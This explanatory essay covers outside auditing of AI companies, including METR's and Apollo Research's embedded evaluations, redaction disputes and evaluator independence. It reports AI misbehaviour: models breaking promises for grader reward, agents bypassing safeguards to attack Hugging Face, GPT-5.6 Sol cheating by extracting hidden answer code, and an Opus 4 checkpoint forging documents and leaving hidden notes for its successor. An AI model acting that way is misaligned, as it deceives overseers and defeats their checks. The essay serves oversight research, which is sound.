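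Ordinary tests can't easily answer this, because a model seeking the grader's approval acts just like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it, so neither copy had an example to imitate.

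In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could finish only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers prefer to compare odds for most of their tests, because percentages can't move far once they are close to 0 or 100. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). Believing that the grader rewarded finishing made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high for the early checkpoint and about 68 times as high for the late one.

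The team also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, to set four influences against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. This took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance among the other three changed little. If later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better, the balance should have shifted in every pair.

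This is strong evidence that the model became more responsive to its grader during that run, but it was only one run, and the growth was weak or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises less often than the original, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty.

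This study required access to more than the finished model. An OpenAI researcher carried out most of the training, so the study was not an independent audit. Its results also can't show which rewards caused the change.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes routine third-party testing of checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. A model might show signs of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, partway through training and later learn to hide them. A developer could run an outsider's fixed set of tests on its checkpoints, or let the outsider query them directly and follow up on anything odd. The tests could run alongside training, so they wouldn't have to delay a release.

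Apollo plans to offer such assessments itself, and says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training. The access it asks for has some precedent in GPT-5, for which OpenAI says it gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Academics can use the first three methods on any open-weight model, and can compare checkpoints on most fully open ones. They can find out whether an auditing method works at all, or whether a certain kind of training can produce a certain flaw. But they can't tell from this work whether Claude or GPT has the same flaw, or how severe it is.

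Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two open-weight models that the non-profit Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average pull of the grader on one coding-style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The effect had the same direction in both models, but a researcher who had studied only gpt-oss-120b would have badly overestimated its size in Kimi K2.5.

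The invented documents may explain some of the difference, since they were about OpenAI and may have been less relevant to Kimi. Redwood also noticed that gpt-oss was quicker to learn to seek rewards. A researcher trying to predict the effect in a closed model has the same difficulty, with even less information about how the company trained it.

Stand-ins are more useful when a researcher can check the result on the closed model, as with the attacks that carried over to GPT-4 and Claude 2. If an attack works on both, the closed model has that weakness, however it works internally. If it fails on the closed model, the researcher has learned only that this attack doesn't carry over. Stand-ins also can't be used to study abilities that so far exist only in the strongest closed models.

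### Giving access without giving away the model

Companies worry that outsiders with deeper access will leak what they see. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to match each kind of access to its risks. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three workshops and individual consultations, 39 experts in all. This is part of their access-risk matrix:

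| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, because an attacker could insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. They note that queries also carry risk, because someone can train a copy of the model on a large number of its answers. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative.

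The matrix probably makes fine-tuning look more dangerous than it has to be. An auditor who tampers with the version customers use could harm all of them, but one who fine-tunes a separate copy can't, as long as the company deletes it afterwards. The company would have to keep that copy on its own machines, because a leaked copy could still be dangerous.

Casper and colleagues had already proposed ways to give auditors deep access while protecting the weights. One is de facto white-box access through an interface that never releases the weights. The company has to choose carefully what the interface returns, because an outsider could reconstruct the weights from some internal measurements. Alternatively, the company can bring auditors to a secure room at its offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that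 employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

The non-profits EleutherAI and OpenMined have demonstrated that an evaluator can remotely query training data without seeing it. In their demonstration, the evaluator wrote a search program using mock data with the same structure as the real data, and EleutherAI reviewed the program before running it on more than 200,000 private documents. The evaluator was looking for three fairly harmless biological agents, as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and received only a summary of the results.

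The search found 79% of the known documents about one bacterium but only 57% of those about influenza. Only 11% of the documents it flagged for a third agent, a respiratory virus, were relevant. An evaluator who could read the documents might have noticed these problems and improved the search terms. The evaluator also could not confirm that EleutherAI had run the program on the promised data, which would matter a great deal with a company that had something to hide. The two groups left queries on hidden weights for future work.

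Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit in a few sentences. A company can protect training data or millions of answers by keeping them on its own computers and limiting how much anyone can take out. Those limits don't protect a training method that an auditor could remember and describe, so for that the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

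## Auditors working inside AI companies

Confidentiality agreements matter most for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company and have access to some of its internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host such teams in the second half of 2026. The evaluators can learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal, but the company decides how much they see and has a say in what they publish.

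### Why evaluators want access before release

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before launch. By then the company may have been using the model internally for some time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model could do serious harm during that time, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that can't be assessed by testing the model alone, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.

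The Hugging Face incident strengthened this argument. In summer 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents bypassed their safeguards and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Apollo Research says that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This is almost certainly right, since the final checkpoint did not exist at that point.

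It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any outsider would get, and the attack still happened. An embedded team might have asked beforehand whether the test environment was secure, though, and could have started investigating sooner.

A June 2026 test gives another reason to want more access. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an online interface to estimate how long a software task could be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before the model failed half the time. But the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

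METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported similar behaviour internally. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. Apollo Research soon had this problem with GPT-6 Astra.

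OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and says their review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### METR's pilot with four companies

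METR had already negotiated better terms for a broader project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. It examines whether the AI agents these companies used internally could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which confidential facts it could disclose. It then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

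METR examined whether the agents had the means to cause harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

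The pilot examined whole companies instead of individual products, so it could cover models that might never go on sale. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have left without METR telling the public. A company with bad results could therefore have left unnoticed. None of the four did, but another company could have joined and left without outsiders knowing.

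METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with companies affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions that companies requested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have made it easier for them to take part, but a customer or legislator would probably want to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

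### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research.

On 12 August 2026, METR staff began studying that subject inside Anthropic. A month later, Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive such access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

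EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got workspace and company equipment, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. The redactions could still remove evidence for those conclusions.

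The work that began in August led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company that automates much of its research could improve its models faster than anyone can test them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for about eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews, and Anthropic provided measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

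The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly this score rose in two periods:

acceleration = yearly gain since October 2025 / yearly gain from March 2024 to October 2025

If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 1.9.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
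|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models. The scores cover well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic's models now do so well on many of the tests that further improvement is becoming hard to measure.

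Adding recent internal models to the assessment raised its estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An outsider with only public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If the causes simply add up, a company working at twice its old pace would work at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

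In its assessment, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life", or early hints that it might soon do so. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

The public can't properly check the conclusion about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecast details. The index scores remain, so readers can still examine the trend in capabilities, but they know much less about its causes or how long it may continue.

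Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, particularly for a report about what makes AI research faster, but the same information would help a legislator decide whether the acceleration calls for new rules. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and a redacted version to the public. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

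METR could at least tell readers that redactions had affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because another evaluator could have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Anthropic also narrowed what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that the company had planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Embedding auditors could have helped here, because an outsider can't tell from a model's answers how much computing power a company devotes to safety.

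METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it said was more likely too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

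Anthropic's public sentence may have been accurate, but it made the result sound less close than it was, and outsiders could not have noticed this without the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR checked the company's claim against private records, as an auditor would.

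### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to give evaluators the same kind of access. Ten days later, OpenAI listed four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how OpenAI rewards its models.

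OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that examines models' internal activity). The table compares the agreements' terms, with dashes for missing information.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
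|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | See whether models subvert their alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Find misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | See how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Monitor and debug training by examining models' internals |
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
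| Models and training records | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and transcripts from training and tests | Models' internal activity |
| Contact with staff | Pre-approved staff; Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | — | Works on site with an OpenAI point of contact | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
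| Pay | — | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | — |
| Editorial control | Publishes two reports, including questions it could not assess | Sets its own priorities within the run | Controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models | Publishes findings during the project |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may request it for non-public information | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
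| Escalation | OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | OpenAI's dispute process |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broadest of the four projects. Six people will look for subversion during training, testing and internal use, and check whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. METR will study one training run in more detail. METR can choose what to search for and conduct its own experiments on checkpoints, which should help it find failures that OpenAI didn't think to test for.

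Apollo Research's terms also limit how it can report what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo Research can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may say that the company declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes unwritten information very hard to report.

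Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can test at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but can't publish the results. The public report will therefore leave out the kind of model that was much of the reason evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over the company, but the public will have to trust it to act on the findings.

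Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". It can ask for more access, and it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It calls the pilot a first step and expects a more complete assessment in early 2027.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, was harsher, saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might find problems nobody had thought to mention. Von Arx also pointed out that conversations with staff help evaluators find what they have missed. An evaluator who needs OpenAI's involvement before talking to an engineer may never hear about a problem the engineer is afraid to raise.

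OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected these relationships to deepen. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it had a process for turning what they learned informally into official statements. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for important safety claims.

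The reply is a fair defence of starting small. OpenAI has to protect its secrets, and both sides may learn from six weeks on a limited question how to run a larger project. But Altman had promised employee-level access without such limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord, but concludes that it does not keep Altman's promise, and the programme's terms support that conclusion.

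### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

No official standard existed, as OpenAI said, but evaluators had already proposed several. The AI Assurance Levels from Brundage and colleagues describe how much the reader of an audit still has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors study a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. At AAL-3, they leave fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously and can rule out significant deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the best current practice, recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 impossible for now.

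METR's work at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The evaluators used private data and interviews to study the company as a whole, but they examined only one subject and could not check how Anthropic divided its computing power. Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1 because it covers a few models and selected tests over six weeks. Apollo Research could come closer to AAL-2 if OpenAI provides the records it has promised. None of these auditors could rule out that a company had withheld something important.

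An audit's conclusion can also go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to withdraw it when those conditions change. METR's figure for Anthropic is for October 2026. If the company's research keeps speeding up, the figure could soon be too low, and auditors on another eleven-week visit would discover the change only after it had happened.

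The AI Evaluator Forum, which brings evaluation groups together, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators can use it to report the terms of a project so that readers can compare projects. SecureBio and METR were among its early users, with METR using it for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Reporting against AEF-1 makes restrictions harder to overlook, though it doesn't give an evaluator more access.

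AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets more demanding terms for work inside companies. More than 100 people signed this open letter of 18 September, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and many university professors. It asks companies to do the following:

- choose independent evaluators and leave them full editorial control
- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree
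- let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and talk freely to the board
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding
- give them the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties

Both companies do fairly well on the number of evaluators. OpenAI chose four organisations with different specialities, and Anthropic has METR for risks from AI agents and research automation, SecureBio for biology, and Accenture. Transluce can also communicate directly with a board committee, which is one of the letter's requests.

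Anthropic has promised auditors more access than OpenAI has, though its decision to drop the computing check shows that a company can still refuse requests under an "employee-like" arrangement. OpenAI's pilots clearly fall short of employee-like access, because a senior employee assessing the same risks would not normally need permission to speak to each colleague.

Neither company fully meets the letter's terms on publication. The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and Transluce's agreement is similarly broad. Much of what Anthropic removed may well have been intellectual property, but the public can't tell how much.

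Evaluators helped write these standards. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Transluce's chief executive signed the letter. These evaluators had a professional interest in asking for more access. That gives readers some reason to question how much access evaluators need, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI from keeping a promise it made in nearly the same words as the standards.

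### How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator with excellent access can still be reluctant to use it against the company that granted it. Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

Although METR refuses payment from AI companies, it used free tokens from Anthropic for the November assessment, mostly to analyse data. Gyges points out that such tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, are worth money, possibly millions of dollars. They are probably not METR's main source of support, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The OpenAI credits it used for the Hugging Face investigation equal about 0.6% of that. The larger difficulty is that evaluators need access to a company's models to study them, and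 no donor can replace that access if the company withdraws it.

The other evaluators have different financial ties. Apollo Research earns money from evaluations, so losing a client would hurt it directly. Goodfire's position is more awkward, since the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Mowshowitz observes that refusing so much money suggests some independence, but also thinks the project looks much like contract work. The project's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, so it makes more sense to judge Goodfire as a consultant than as an auditor.

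Equity creates a more obvious conflict, because an evaluator who owns shares may lose money by publishing bad news. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Gyges is concerned about indirect links. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. According to Gyges, the foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

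Gyges adds that METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. These links don't show that anyone influenced METR's findings. But an accounting firm with similar links to a client would have to explain them, and readers of METR's reports may reasonably expect METR to do the same.

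Social ties are harder to regulate. METR disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff, because an accountant normally can't audit someone they have dated or lived with.

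Strict rules would exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a more practical safeguard: a waiting period before people move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. OpenAI's terms for embedded assessments include such periods. One member of the team for METR's November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. That was a sensible response, but a waiting period would have avoided the problem.

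OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who joins its pilot, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to check people with access to its most valuable models. But OpenAI could also use this power to exclude an evaluator who had criticised it, and the public might never learn why. Transluce could reduce this risk by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and on what grounds.

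Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to help them. In October, OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. NPR reports that the three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedding. Korbak described the November terms as a quiet retreat from an "awkward overpromise". Employees who saw the dismissals might hesitate to tell an outsider about a problem, even if the firings had nothing to do with the evaluators.

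Gyges's complaint about size is also hard to dismiss. METR had about 35 employees when Gyges wrote, while Anthropic had thousands. Two and a half people can investigate a well-chosen question but can't monitor the whole company, so what Anthropic lets them study matters a great deal.

The November assessment tests Gyges's claim that METR could not be a meaningful check. METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic about a warning threshold, criticised its wording and told readers how much it had redacted. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably have said less. But the main finding was not especially embarrassing for Anthropic, because Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building AI as a leading concern, and investors may like to hear that a company's models are improving twice as fast. A report that Anthropic was neglecting safety work would have been a harder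 test of METR's independence, but Anthropic had dropped the check that might have led to such a report.

Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its regulator away. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Tenured professors would depend less on a company's goodwill, but few could leave their students for eleven weeks. Even under the Illinois law, each company will choose its own auditor.

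## Whether audits change how models are trained

A company that receives a critical audit can correct the report that the auditor criticised, add a filter or other safeguard around the model, delay the release, or change how it trains the model. Only the last gives academics influence over training, and it is the hardest to confirm from outside the company.

A company may have already planned a change that it makes after an audit. The evidence needed to rule this out depends on the kind of change.

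| Company's response | Evidence that the audit caused it |
|---|---|
| Corrected report | Dated versions from before and after the review, with the auditor's comments |
| Added safeguard | An attack that worked before the change and fails after it, and a company record naming the audit as the reason |
| Delayed release | A launch date set before the finding, and a record of why the company moved it |
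| Changed training | The training plan from before the finding, the decision to alter it, and ideally a comparison of models trained with and without the change |

Outsiders can sometimes get the evidence for a corrected report. For the other three they mostly depend on records that only the company has.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best evidence that an outside audit can change a commercial AI product comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii told men from women in photographs. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another), so a product could score well while failing on many people with darker skin. The researchers built a more balanced collection from photographs of members of parliament and measured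 the error rate separately for men and women with darker and lighter skin.

The auditors tested the products in May 2017 through the same online interfaces that paying developers used. They sent the results privately to the companies in December, then published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

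| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

The gaps narrowed mainly because the three products improved on darker-skinned women, for whom error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates fell too, by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

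The timing suggests that the audit caused at least some of this. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates. But IBM responded so quickly that it may already have been working on the problem.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. This is unlikely for Amazon. If its error rate for darker-skinned women had also fallen by 17.7 percentage points, it would have been about 49% in 2017, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the audit made a difference to the companies it named.

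After updating its product, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the researchers measured 17% in the repeat test. IBM had counted only the answers its product gave with more than 99% confidence.

IBM and Microsoft probably changed their training data, since both stressed the importance of data in their announcements. The researchers never saw the data, so even here they had to infer the change from public statements and better results.

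Language models are a harder case. Telling men from women in the researchers' photographs had an agreed right answer, and the companies had a commercial reason to fix the errors because doing so made the product more accurate overall. But flattery by a language model can be popular with users, as it was in OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A language model also does thousands of tasks, and retraining it to improve one can make others worse.

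Even in face analysis, the improvement didn't extend to every task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

### A corrected risk report

The auditor of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had its main visible effect on the report itself. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level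 researcher within three months, and Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on the survey questions and other private material. Five of the 16 employees surveyed first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misread the question or changed their minds. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

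The survey had larger problems than the miscount. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who saw a 40% chance gave the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. Employees also learned from the survey that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which might have encouraged cautious employees to give the convenient answer.

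METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating dangerous research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR gave Anthropic a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. One covered the report as it stood, and the other assumed Anthropic would make its planned changes. The second version dropped the complaint about the miscount and a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest". It kept four significant issues and three minor ones, including the "less than 50%" option.

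The audit led to a corrected report. The evidence for this is unusually clear, because readers can compare the two versions and see which corrections METR expected. Anthropic had already released the model, and neither correction changed how it behaved. More accurate reports could affect training indirectly if managers use them to decide what to build next, but the review contains no evidence that this happened.

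METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that an earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, after Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its report.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review, although METR was free to say that a review was under way. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. An auditor working under such terms may still find it easier to ask for corrections to the text than for changes to the model.

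### The early version of Claude Opus 4

In one case, a model changed after an outside test. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes tests of an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 in invented workplaces where deception would help the model reach a goal, such as promoting renewable energy. The checkpoint sometimes forged legal documents or left hidden notes for its successor. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or inside the company.

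Apollo Research later tested the version Anthropic released. When given no goal, or a goal without further encouragement, the model schemed about half as often as the early checkpoint. The rate of scheming did not change significantly when the model was told to pursue its goal above everything else.

The improvement may have come from safety training that Anthropic added because of the warning, or from training it had already planned. Apollo Research did not know how Anthropic had trained the checkpoint or what it intended to do next. METR later asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" that the company's own material described in early snapshots, and about its measures against it. Anthropic may therefore have been working on a similar problem already. It could settle the question by publishing its training plan from before the warning and the decisions it made afterwards.

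Apollo Research also became unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It said it would have been better to recommend that Anthropic investigate the source of the scheming and do more safety training before deployment. That would have been more useful to the people who train the model, because they can't learn what to fix from "do not deploy".

### An outside test of a new training method

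Outsiders can avoid much of this uncertainty about cause by joining the training experiment. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint study of training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

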